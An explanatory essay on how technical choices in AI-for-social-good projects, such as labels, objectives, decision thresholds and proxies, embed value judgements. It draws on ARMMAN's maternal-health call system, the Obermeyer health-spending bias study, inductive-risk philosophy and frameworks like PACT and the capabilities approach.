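# Whose Values Count When AI Systems Are Designed for Social Good

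## The decisions inside an AI project for social good

AI for social good means projects that use artificial intelligence for public benefit, in areas such as health, food aid or welfare, rather than for profit. They differ from commercial AI mainly in who brings the problem. Kshirsagar, Robinson and colleagues explain in *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (2021) that charities, social enterprises and governments bring it, often because no private company has solved it. The field loosely follows the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which *A definition, benchmark and database of AI for social good initiatives* (2021) recommended as a yardstick for tracking such work.

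In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers forecasts of the start of the monsoon up to four weeks ahead, early enough to change crops or plant more land, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*. In conservation, Kshirsagar's group at Microsoft has worked on counting cattle and other herd animals in satellite images to check whether protection policies are working. In health, the Indian charity ARMMAN uses a system named SAHELI to choose which pregnant women and new mothers its health workers should phone each week. SAHELI has reached more than 350,000 mothers since it went into service in April 2022, as Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues report in *Decisions and Deployment* (2026).

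Many AI projects for social good never get past the proposal stage. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) surveyed 112 papers on AI agents for social good (systems that plan or act with some independence) and found only 28 that mentioned any real use or small-scale test, though they judged mostly from titles and abstracts. Project owners also seldom explain publicly what they mean by "good", as Züger, State and Winter complain in *Impact Matters!* (2026). But anyone who builds a project gives the word a meaning through a series of choices that can look purely technical.

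### What a model is made of

A system like ARMMAN's relies on a predictive model, a formula that takes in known facts about a case and returns an estimate of something unknown. The facts might be a woman's age and how often she answered the phone last month, and the estimate might be a 35 per cent chance that she will listen next week. Software works out the formula from training data, a collection of past cases with known answers. Each case's known answer is called its label, which here is "listened" or "did not listen".

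The software fits the formula by making a quantity called the objective function as large or as small as possible. For instance, it might minimise the gap between the model's estimates and the labels. The last choice is the decision threshold, the cut-off that turns an estimate into an action. If staff phone every woman whose estimated chance of listening is below 50 per cent, they will call some who would have listened anyway and miss some who were about to stop. Raising the cut-off to 70 per cent reaches more of the women who were about to stop, but wastes more calls on those who would have listened anyway.

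### One hundred calls, one thousand mothers

A hypothetical charity sends recorded health advice by phone to 1,000 pregnant women and new mothers. Some lose interest. A live call from a health worker can bring some of them back, but the staff can make only 100 such calls a week, so the charity wants a model to choose who gets them. Live calls are even scarcer in practice. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) gives the figures for ARMMAN, a real charity, as 200,000 mothers and 1,000 live calls a week.

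Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list the points in a system's development where stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects, could reasonably want a say:

- authorising the use of AI at all
- collecting and selecting data
- labelling the data
- choosing the type of model
- setting the training objective and the measures of success
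- fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model towards wanted behaviour
- evaluating the system and deciding whether to deploy it
- refining its behaviour once it is running

They argue that a small number of people currently make most of these choices. The phone project can skip fine-tuning because the charity trains a small model from scratch. It still involves all the other decisions, as well as the choice of threshold.

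Instead of building a model, the charity could call the mothers in rotation, so that each gets a call every ten weeks, and spend the money on another health worker. ARMMAN's first field trial gives some evidence against rotation. Verma and colleagues report that, over seven weeks and among 23,003 women, rotating calls reduced the drop in listening by 5 per cent compared with no live calls, a difference that could easily be chance, while calls chosen by a model reduced it by 32 per cent. The direct comparison between the two ways of calling was less conclusive. So there is a decent case for using a model to choose whom to call. But this disadvantages the woman who would have had her turn in the tenth week, because she may now never reach the top of the list.

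The next decision is what data to collect. When a woman registers, ARMMAN records details such as her age, education, income bracket, phone ownership, number of children and preferred language. It does not record caste or religion, and *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) describes using income and education as markers of disadvantage when testing for fairness. Leaving out caste protects women from misuse of that sensitive information, but it also means nobody could see directly whether the model passed over women of one caste. In the imagined project, the data can also misrepresent a mother who shares her husband's phone, because the model treats the household's response to a call as hers.

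The label determines which women count as doing well, though it looks like the least interesting choice. ARMMAN counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and the average message is about a minute long. Engagement is a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for health, which is what the charity cares about. A woman who leaves the phone playing on a table counts as doing well, and so does a faithful listener who is seriously ill. A woman who hangs up because her midwife has already told her everything counts as doing badly, and she may get a call that someone else needed.

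Listening is only a proxy for better health, though ARMMAN had earlier evidence linking regular listening to better care. In *Beyond Listenership* (2025), Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues describe a randomised trial with more than 34,000 women that tested whether the extra listening prompted by live calls had the same effect. They then surveyed some of the women, asking 23 questions about health knowledge and habits. In the first two of three cohorts, women who had received calls did better on three questions, which asked whether they still took iron after the birth, whether they still took calcium, and what the baby had weighed. Only the calcium and birth-weight results were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and with 23 questions one would expect about one such result by chance. The third cohort showed no significant difference. The evidence that the calls improve health is weaker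 than the evidence that they increase listening, which is fairly strong.

The type of model matters less here, though it still affects people. A short points table may predict a little less accurately than a neural network, but a health worker can use it to explain to a mother why nobody called her.

The choice of objective brings the mothers' interests into open conflict. Suppose the 1,000 mothers fall into three groups (the numbers are invented). Six hundred are steady listeners who each have a 90 per cent chance of listening next week, which a live call raises to 92 per cent. Another 250 are wavering, and a call raises their chance from 40 per cent to 70. The remaining 150 have nearly stopped listening, and a call raises their chance from 10 per cent to 20.

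| Rule for choosing the 100 | Who gets the calls | Extra listeners expected |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total gain | 100 wavering mothers | 30 |
| Least likely to listen first | 100 who have nearly stopped | 10 |
| Lottery | about 60 steady, 25 wavering, 15 nearly stopped | about 10 |

Helping the mothers who have disengaged most means 20 fewer listeners a week, and data can't settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile. ARMMAN's project moved between these aims as it developed. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes an early stage that began by predicting which women would engage little. The later system looks for the women who "would benefit most" from a call (*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2021). It scores one point for every woman engaged in a week and aims for the largest total over time, which extends the aim in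 the first row of the table over many weeks.

Even with that aim fixed, the training objective can help or hurt. Verma and colleagues compared two versions of the same kind of model, with 3,000 women in each group and 300 calls a week for six weeks. When the model was trained to predict each woman's behaviour accurately, the loss of listening was 10 per cent smaller than in a group that got no live calls. When it was trained to maximise the total listening that its choices would produce, the loss was 31 per cent smaller, so predictive accuracy was the worse objective. Neither version gave extra weight to women who had nearly stopped listening.

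In the phone project, the budget sets the threshold at the score of the hundredth mother on the list. The next mother gets no call, even if the gap between their scores is smaller than the model's margin of error. Eligibility rules act as a second cut-off. In ARMMAN's trial, a woman qualified only if she had answered at least one message in the previous four weeks, and removing inactive women left 19,970 of the 34,453 who had registered. The rule spares staff from calling dead numbers, but it also excludes a woman who lost her phone five weeks ago and has only just replaced it, even though she may need the call more than anyone.

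ARMMAN also limits each woman to one live call, partly out of respect for those who do not want to be chased. In the small project, this limit means the disagreement over the objective hardly matters, because if the groups stay as they are, all 400 wavering and nearly silent mothers will have had their call within four weeks, and the objective will have decided only who went first. At ARMMAN's scale, the objective also affects who gets a call at all. Calling all 200,000 women once would take 200 weeks, but the programme lasts 21 months, so more than half the women would never get a live call whatever the order.

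Then the charity has to decide whether the system works well enough to use. The first rule in the table passes easily if success means more listeners overall, but it fails completely if success means winning back mothers who had nearly stopped listening, since it phones none of them. Once the system is running, somebody must decide how far health workers may depart from the list. Keeping ten calls a week for their own judgement would reduce the expected number of listeners by at most three, and it would give them some chance of noticing a mother whose trouble appears in no database.

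### No single view to read off

One option is to let the people affected decide, and to build the system to follow their combined view. Social choice theory studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision, and what such rules can and cannot achieve. The subject goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that majority preferences can be circular. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth Arrow founded the modern field with his work of 1951. Bachmann and colleagues apply the theory to each point on their list, treating the choice of data or of a success measure as a kind of election.

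Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the task of basing an AI's ethics on society's views into three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum was arguing against proposals that an AI should get its ethics this way, either by picking them up from the people around it or by working out what humanity would want if it were wiser. The approach appeals to designers because it would spare them from imposing their own ethics on anyone. Baum replies that society has no single view to find, because each of the three decisions can change the answer.

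The phone project illustrates this. Suppose each mother votes for the rule that gives her the best chance of a call this week. If all 1,000 vote, the lottery wins with 600 votes, since steady listeners get nothing under the other two rules. If the charity gives standing only to the 400 at risk of dropping out, the largest-gain rule wins by 250 to 150. That rule also wins if the charity adds up expected benefits across all 1,000 instead of counting votes. The method of measurement can change the result too. If a woman often hangs up, that suggests she does not value the messages, but in an interview she might explain that they arrive while she is at work. Baum gives a larger example of this problem. Across 41 studies of how much less people value a future gain than a present one, the yearly discount rate ranged from minus 6 per cent, which makes the future worth more, to infinity, which makes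 it worth nothing.

Baum argues that an AI system cannot settle these three questions itself, because any procedure for settling them already needs an answer to them. For example, a vote on who may vote requires a list of voters, and women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Designers who decline to answer the questions still choose an answer by default, as Microsoft found with Tay, a chatbot that learned from whoever wrote to it. Its rule of aggregation was, in effect, to give the most weight to the users who wrote most, so a small group of persistent users was able to teach it obscenities.

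The argument shows that somebody must decide before the system runs, but not that it has to be an engineer. A charity's board or a legislature could do it. Bachmann and colleagues would let a democratic body, perhaps a council that deliberates with expert advice, decide at least one such question: how much weight to give each group's preferences. That may well be fairer than leaving it to the developers, though someone still has to choose the council. Baum allows that consulting many people can reduce how far designers impose their own views, and that the method of combining answers makes no difference when everyone consulted agrees. But the 1,000 mothers do not agree, because each group does best under a different rule.

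## Why technical choices are value judgements

The main argument that choosing the label and the cut-off involves value judgements predates machine learning and comes from the philosophy of science. It challenges the view, which an engineer could hold even while agreeing that the charity's board should choose the phone project's aims, that these choices are technical details. The argument concerns inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on evidence that falls short of proof.

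### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued in four steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
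4. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner pointed out that we want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but need much less certainty before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. We can't determine from the evidence alone how sure to be in either case. The 5 per cent significance level applied to ARMMAN's health results is a convention for how sure to be, and a stricter or looser one would have changed which results counted as significant.

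Other critics had already pointed out that values guide which problems scientists study, and that scientists have biases. Defenders of value-free science could answer that choosing a problem happens before the research starts and that bias is a failing. Rudner wanted an argument that would hold even for a perfect scientist, so he based it on setting the standard of proof, which is part of the research itself.

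Rudner placed the value judgement at the end of research, when the scientist accepts a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found it much earlier in the research. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists read the same slides of rat liver three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours each time, and the seven experts of 1990 settled their disagreements by majority vote. Calling every doubtful slide healthy makes dioxin look safer than it may be, which puts the public at risk, while calling every doubtful slide cancerous may burden industry with needless rules. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because the livers of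 rats given higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning.

Training data has doubtful cases too. Someone at ARMMAN had to decide that a woman counts as engaged only if she listens for about 30 seconds or more.

Douglas gives values a limited role. They help determine how much evidence is enough, but they are not evidence themselves, so wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

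### Could the modeller just report probabilities?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first step. Suppose tests on a batch of polio vaccine make it probable, but not certain, that the batch contains no live virus. The evidence might be good enough for injecting a pet monkey but not for injecting a child. A single decision to accept or reject the batch therefore can't suit both uses, and always applying the child's standard would be needlessly strict for the monkey. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and leave the value judgement to each user, who can weigh the stakes.

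Rudner had anticipated this argument. He held that announcing a probability of 90 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 90 per cent, so the same problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not "accept" that hypothesis either, though he counted the point among the most serious difficulties for his own view and conceded that they might be fatal. Rudner's argument does show that a reported probability can be wrong. But a slightly wrong probability will usually do less harm than a wrong yes or no, so much of Jeffrey's advice still holds.

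A more damaging reply is that the probability itself depends on earlier choices. In the philosopher Daniel Steel's version, cited by Karaca (2021) in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, a probability depends on data, background knowledge and a statistical model that somebody has already accepted. In the dioxin case, scientists calculate the probability from a tumour count, which reflects the pathologists' decisions about doubtful slides. A regulator who receives only the final figure cannot undo those decisions.

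Papers disagree about how far scientists can avoid these value judgements. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, concludes that an ideal scientist who gives weight only to scientific aims could avoid them, though in some cases ought not to. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* defends Jeffrey's ideal where the choice of method adds little uncertainty and the audience is unlikely to misunderstand the figures. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgements, for fundamental practical reasons. Even a result that nobody has yet acted on can do harm if it is wrong. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of a contest to predict people's life outcomes, where the scores suggested that such outcomes are hard to predict. If that conclusion is wrong, governments may pass up useful tools,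 but if they wrongly believe the opposite, they may waste public money on tools that fail the people they were meant to help.

Jeffrey's objection is much weaker against a system that acts on its scores. He argued that we cannot tell from a hypothesis what people will use it for, but the builders of the phone project know what a low score leads to. When the software drops a woman from the call list without anyone reading her score, it applies a rule for accepting and rejecting that a person put into the program.

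Engineers can still sensibly supply probabilities and leave the board to set the cut-off. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) recommends much the same arrangement on technical grounds. He advises training certain common kinds of model on the data as they are, then using the probabilities and the costs of error to work out the decisions. This also makes the value judgement easy to find and change. Some developers instead build the costs into training. Karaca describes a bank whose model depends on whether the bank cares more about taking risks or about security. If that model returns only "accept" or "reject", nobody else has a neutral probability to reuse.

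### From error costs to a threshold

For a system that makes yes-or-no decisions, the third step of Rudner's argument can be stated exactly. A food-aid agency, for example, might use a model to estimate the probability, p, that a registered household no longer qualifies. The agency can then flag the household or leave it alone. Flagging a household that still qualifies is a false alarm, with a loss of c_FP. Leaving one that no longer qualifies is a miss, with a loss of c_FN. Correct decisions have zero loss.

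If the agency flags the household, there is a probability of 1 − p that it has made a mistake, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it leaves the household alone, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Suppose flagging means suspending the household's food parcels, and the agency thinks cutting off a family in need is three times as bad as feeding one that no longer qualifies. The threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. Now suppose flagging only means phoning to check the household's details, and a miss is three times as bad as a wasted call. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25.

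If 100 households each have a 40 per cent chance of no longer qualifying, suspending them all would wrongly cut off about 60, a loss of 180 units, while leaving them alone would mean a loss of only 40. Phoning them all would waste about 60 calls, a loss of 60, while not phoning would mean a loss of 120. So the agency should phone these households and keep feeding them. As in Jeffrey's example of the child and the monkey, the same probability is high enough to justify one action but not the other.

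Any fixed threshold t is right only if a false alarm is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a miss.

| Threshold | How bad a false alarm must be, compared with a miss |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | one ninth as bad |
| 0.25 | one third as bad |
| 0.50 | equally bad |
| 0.75 | three times as bad |
| 0.90 | nine times as bad |

A team that has never discussed how harmful each kind of error is still treats people according to one of these ratios. Amsterdam's officials had to pick a cut-off for a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. Often the ratio comes from the software's default setting. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to the widely used programming library scikit-learn, gives 0.5 as the default threshold and warns that it is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

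Judging a model by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. They point out that maximising accuracy in criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. When people cannot agree on how much worse one error is than the other, they suggest testing the model across a range of plausible ratios. Choosing the range is still a judgement about what is at stake, but people who cannot agree on a ratio of 3 to 1 might well agree that it lies between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1.

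The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 40 in every 100 households with a score of 40 per cent have stopped qualifying. It also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, although losing a month of parcels is much worse for a family with no savings. Finally, it assumes that the agency can decide each case separately. With a fixed quota, such as the phone project's 100 calls a week, the cut-off doesn't show how the charity weighs the two errors. The value judgements then lie in the size of the budget and in what the ranking measures.

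### Spending as a stand-in for need

Adjusting the threshold cannot fix a model that predicts the wrong thing. The best-known example comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. Many use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used product with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

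The software automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the gap in health closed, would have raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

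The software's inputs did not include race, but its label, the patient's medical spending, introduced a racial bias. The software predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients, which would count as fair under one of several competing definitions. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care, so the software treated them as healthier than they were.

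The researchers then trained new models on the same data and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total spending, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in national data on about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with spending. The new label cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

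This is strong evidence that the choice of label can decide who gets help, since nothing else differed between the new models. It is weaker evidence that the number of chronic conditions is the right label. Records include a condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who seldom see a doctor may still look healthier than they are. Extra care also does not always help the sickest patients most, just as the mothers least likely to listen gained less from a call than those who were wavering.

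Later work has turned the finding into a general warning. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) advises organisations to write down what they would ideally predict, compare it with what their software actually predicts, and check whether people with the same score have the same real need. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) describes five ways in which a proxy can mislead. One is that past treatment changes the recorded outcomes. For example, a patient who stayed out of hospital because of good care can look like someone who never needed that care.

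### Value judgements, mistakes and choices that affect nobody

Whether the spending label was a value judgement or a mistake depends on the programme's purpose. If the hospital wanted to reach the sickest patients, the label was wrong by the hospital's own standard, and data were enough to show it. If the hospital mainly wanted to prevent expensive treatment, spending was a more reasonable thing to predict, and anyone who objects to the result is objecting to the aim, a dispute that more data would not settle.

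Other errors do not depend on one's aims. Elkan found one in the table of costs that comes with a well-known set of German credit data. In the table, lending to a customer who defaults costs 5, refusing a customer who would have repaid costs 1, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. But a refused loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied, so the two kinds of refusal cannot have different costs. The table counts a missed profit as a loss without counting an earned profit as a gain. This does not change the threshold for refusing a loan, which is a one-in-six chance of default either way, but it makes the totals wrong. Suppose one bank has one customer of each of the four types, and another has four customers who all borrow and repay. The second bank is 8 units better off, whatever one's view of risk or fairness, but the table puts the difference at 6.

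A mistake about base rates can do more harm. Suppose only one in ten households on the food-aid agency's list no longer qualifies, so the agency trains its model on a sample in which half no longer qualify, to give it enough examples. Under Elkan's correction, a score of 0.80 then corresponds to a true probability of about 0.31. If the agency doesn't correct the scores, this statistical error will lead it to suspend families who probably still qualify, despite its value judgement that the threshold should be 0.75 to protect them.

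Some technical choices are not value judgements. Douglas accepts that values have no role where the chance of error is negligible, or where an error would affect nothing outside the research, and gives the physics of atom beams as an example. The phone project's choice of file format probably doesn't depend on values either.

Philosophers disagree about how much of machine learning falls into this harmless group. Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that values enter even the inferences an algorithm draws, because data never single out one conclusion and something else has to settle which one to draw. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, replies that some arguments of this kind are hasty, since engineers often have good reasons for a design that concern only how well it learns from data, but agrees that putting those reasons into practice always involves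 other judgements too. How many mistakes are acceptable also depends on how a program is used. In one of Johnson's examples, a program that recognises human shapes can acceptably make many more mistakes when it switches on an office light than when it steers a car.

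## What counts as social good, and who decides

A company can judge a product partly by whether people pay for it. Projects for social good mostly lack that test because, as Berendt (2018) points out in *AI for the Common Good?!*, the people who benefit are usually not the ones who pay. The builders need another standard for a good result, and the main standards can lead to different judgments of the same project.

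In a hypothetical health district, 10,000 women give birth each year. Most live near a clinic, but 1,000 live in hill villages with bad roads and no phone signal. The district can afford only one of two programmes. The first is an AI phone service that reads women's messages and refers women with warning signs to a clinic. The second is a team of midwives who travel round the hill villages.

| | Women | Serious complications now | With the phone service | With the midwives |
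|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a clinic | 9,000 | 270 | 180 | 270 |
| Hill villages | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Whole district | 10,000 | 370 | 280 | 330 |

The phone service cuts the district's complication rate from 3.7 to 2.8 per cent, but the women at greatest risk do not benefit. The midwives cut it only to 3.3 per cent, and all of that reduction is in the hill villages.

### Expert principles

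Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *How to Design AI for Social Good*, begin with a definition. AI for social good means designing, developing and deploying AI systems in ways that do at least one of two things. They may prevent, reduce or resolve problems that harm human life or the natural world, or they may enable developments that are "socially preferable" or environmentally sustainable. From a review of 27 projects, some successful and some not, the researchers then drew seven factors for designers to consider:

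- setting requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and testing in small steps from the laboratory outwards
- guarding against people who manipulate the data behind a prediction
- fitting the intervention to the people who receive it
- fitting explanations to those people too, and being open about the system's purpose
- protecting privacy and obtaining consent for the use of personal data
- fairness suited to the situation
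- leaving people free to give things their own meaning

The first factor proved useful in software for planning patrols against poachers. The developers had assumed fairly flat ground and learned only from field tests that the routes were wrong. Designers may leave out a factor if they have a clear and morally defensible reason. Floridi and colleagues warn that even satisfying all seven factors does not guarantee a good result.

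The phone service fits the definition because it reduces a problem that harms human life. The seven factors would probably make it safer and more considerate, but they don't help the district choose between building it and hiring midwives. Floridi and colleagues accept that something other than AI is sometimes more effective, but the district still has to decide whether "effective" means preventing the most complications or helping the women in most danger. They also think that sorting projects into "for social good" and "not for social good" is too crude, and they leave open who should judge the factors. Their account is more useful to a team that has already chosen its project.

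### The UN goals as a checklist

The Sustainable Development Goals have more political authority than a list drawn up by academics, because the UN's member governments agreed on them in 2015. One target under the third goal, good health and well-being, is to reduce maternal deaths worldwide to below 70 per 100,000 live births by 2030.

Both programmes would satisfy that criterion, so a checklist doesn't help anyone choose between them. A closer reading of the goals gives a reason to prefer each. The target is an average, and the phone service would improve it more if deaths fell in proportion to complications. But in the same agreement, governments promised to try to reach the people furthest behind first, which favours the midwives.

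In *Rethinking AI for Good*, Hardcastle, Raman and colleagues (2024) argue that assuming a project is good because it serves one of the goals can hide how it pursues that goal and what it does in practice for the people it is supposed to help. The objection is fair, but it applies to using the goals as proof that a project is good. They are still useful as a list of problems worth working on.

### Total welfare

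Classical utilitarianism does rank the two programmes. It holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total welfare,

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ,

where each u stands for how well one person fares. If every complication does the same amount of harm, the phone service wins by 90 to 40. This isn't a callous answer. Under the midwife programme 50 more women have a serious complication, and each of them could reasonably ask why she counted for less than a woman in the hills.

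*Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) rejects total welfare as the standard for AI projects. Bondi, Xu and colleagues suspect that it appeals to computer scientists because it turns a moral decision into maximising an objective function. One of their objections is that maximising a total favours the majority, much as a model trained mostly on one group may serve a smaller group badly. This is only partly right, because a total depends on how much each person gains as well as how many people gain. If a complication in the hills did more than 2.25 times as much harm as one near a clinic, perhaps because the hospital is a day's journey away, the midwives would produce more total welfare.

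Their objection about distribution is stronger. Gains of a given size add up to the same total whoever receives them. The total also does not count individual rights separately, and people's stated preferences may reflect the hardship they live in. Bondi and colleagues make the same points against a looser rule, that any net improvement on the present counts as good. Both programmes pass that test, but so would one that made the hill women worse off, as long as the other women gained more than the hill women lost.

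### The capabilities approach

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed an alternative based on what people are actually able to do. As Bondi and colleagues summarize it, a "functioning" is something a person may value doing or being, such as working or being healthy. A "capability" is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, and a person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings open to her.

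Capabilities depend on a person's characteristics, the resources she can use and her surroundings. A woman in the hills may own a phone and have a legal right to free hospital care, but without a signal or a passable road, she still lacks the capability to give birth safely. Providing everyone with the same resource, such as an AI phone service, therefore doesn't give everyone the same opportunity.

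Bondi and colleagues turn this into a test for AI projects, but they word it in two ways that give different results here. On the stricter wording, a project contributes to social good only if it takes concrete steps towards empowering all members of the affected community. Both projects fail, since the phone service does nothing for the hill villages and the midwives do nothing for the other 9,000 women. On the looser wording, the measure is how much a project adds to people's real freedoms, especially those of marginalised groups. The midwives do well here, though it is unclear how much priority marginalised groups should get. Most people who prefer the midwives when they prevent 40 complications would probably change their minds if they prevented only four.

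Somebody also has to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum proposed a list of central ones, including bodily integrity and control over one's environment. Bondi and colleagues instead follow Sen and leave the choice to the community. They offer a framework for making that choice, called PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies).

### PACT's questions, and what happens when people disagree

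PACT consists of twelve guiding questions, worded so that nobody can answer them with a yes or a no and tick a box. The first five are about the partnership:

- How do the researchers identify the affected communities, and who represents marginalised groups?
- How will the work continue in the long term, and how could the partners end it?
- What do people receive for their time, and does it respect them as partners?
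- How will the project take in the views of many different groups?
- What concerns do people raise, and what happens about them?

Another four questions help the partners choose which capabilities to pursue: what people want to be able to do, what the most vulnerable want first, how well the project's values match the community's, and whether any of the capabilities are "fertile", meaning that they help to secure others. For example, learning to read can help someone find work and take part in politics. The last three questions are for judging the results: how the system has changed everyone's capabilities, whether it has damaged any that people value, and what part the AI researcher should play.

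In the hypothetical district, asking these questions would bring the hill women into the discussion before anyone had settled on a phone service. Those involved would quickly learn that the service would work only where there is a signal.

It is harder to decide what to do if the two groups of women want different things. Bondi and colleagues distrust simple voting because a majority might back a polluting factory by a river that would badly harm the people living beside it. If each woman in the district voted for the programme that helps her, the phone service would win by 9,000 to 1,000.

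PACT relies on deliberation instead. In moderated discussions, participants look for an "overlapping consensus", a core set of decisions that people with different values can all reasonably accept. One model is vTaiwan, a public consultation programme that used an online tool called Pol.is to look for common ground on new laws. For example, the women might agree to pay for midwives this year and the phone service next year.

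If the parties can't agree, the project may have to stop. PACT gives community representatives the power to end it, and Bondi and colleagues would rather discover a deep conflict early than after years of work. Their example is a conflict between designers who want to prevent poaching and a community that finds hunting elephants acceptable. Stopping makes sense there because the community never wanted the system. It is a worse option in the health district, where 370 women a year will continue to have serious complications if neither programme starts.

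PACT limits what the community can decide. Bondi and colleagues hold that nobody should lose basic entitlements for the sake of overall welfare, and a local consensus could not overturn that. Berendt distinguishes substantive accounts, which name the things that are good, from procedural accounts, which describe a fair way of working out what is good. PACT is mainly procedural with a substantive limit, and it would be dangerous without one, because a community can agree to treat some of its members badly.

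Bondi and colleagues proposed PACT but did not test it against other ways of running a project. They describe two workshops on AI and tuberculosis in Mumbai, where participants identified needs that AI researchers alone would have missed. But the participants they list are experts, charities, health officials, companies and researchers, not patients.

### What people in three UK communities meant by public good

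The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked people directly. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) reports on workshops held in late 2024 with 47 people in Belfast, Southampton and Brixton, London. Pairs of local researchers helped design the sessions and recruited people whom AI research usually leaves out. A third of the participants had experience of poverty, 26 per cent had a disability and 19 per cent had faced exclusion because of their citizenship. The methods included interviews, collages and role play, such as deciding how a doctor's surgery should use AI.

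The participants took public good to mean something "wholly good" that brings real benefits to everyone, rather than a trade-off that suits the majority. They stressed fairness, community and a decent standard of living. Many liked the idea of AI making public services more efficient, but they did not want efficiency for its own sake or if it meant losing human care. They would not accept any real risk of discrimination.

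Participants in Southampton did not reach agreement about free speech and the freedom to offend, and some in Belfast doubted that efficiency was compatible with fairness. People with dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) were often much keener on AI than others, because it had helped them with tasks such as writing emails. Hearing from them made at least one cynical participant more hopeful.

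These findings are some evidence that people do not mean total welfare when they talk about public good. The capabilities approach comes closer. But 47 people chosen for their experience of exclusion do not represent the country, and O'Keeffe does not claim they do. It is also easier to insist on benefits for everyone when describing a good society than when dividing a budget. Neither programme in the health district is "wholly good", but the district still has to choose one or do nothing.

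### Good intentions and interested sponsors

Ben Green argues in *"Good" isn't good enough* (2019) that computer scientists who work on such projects rely on vague ideas of which parts of society are good or bad, and have no developed view of how societies change. In Bondi and colleagues' summary of his argument, the label "social good" is loose enough to cover both police reform and predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crime. People who support one of these often regard the other as harmful, so good intentions can't be what makes a project good.

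Green also compares the field to a "greedy algorithm", which always takes the best-looking next step. It can miss a much better result that requires a less attractive step first. The health district might improve its phone service every year because each upgrade is cheap and shows quick results, but never build the road that would help the hill villages most.

Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, uses "politics" to mean all the collective processes that affect people's rights, status and resources, not just elections and parties. Green adds in the 2022 version that trying to stay out of politics is itself a conservative position. This is persuasive when a project helps an unjust arrangement last longer, for instance if the phone service gives officials an excuse to put off the road, but less so when the small improvement doesn't get in the way of the large one. Small steps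 are also easier to test and reverse, which is why Floridi and colleagues recommend them. And showing that engineers need a theory of social change doesn't establish which theory is right.

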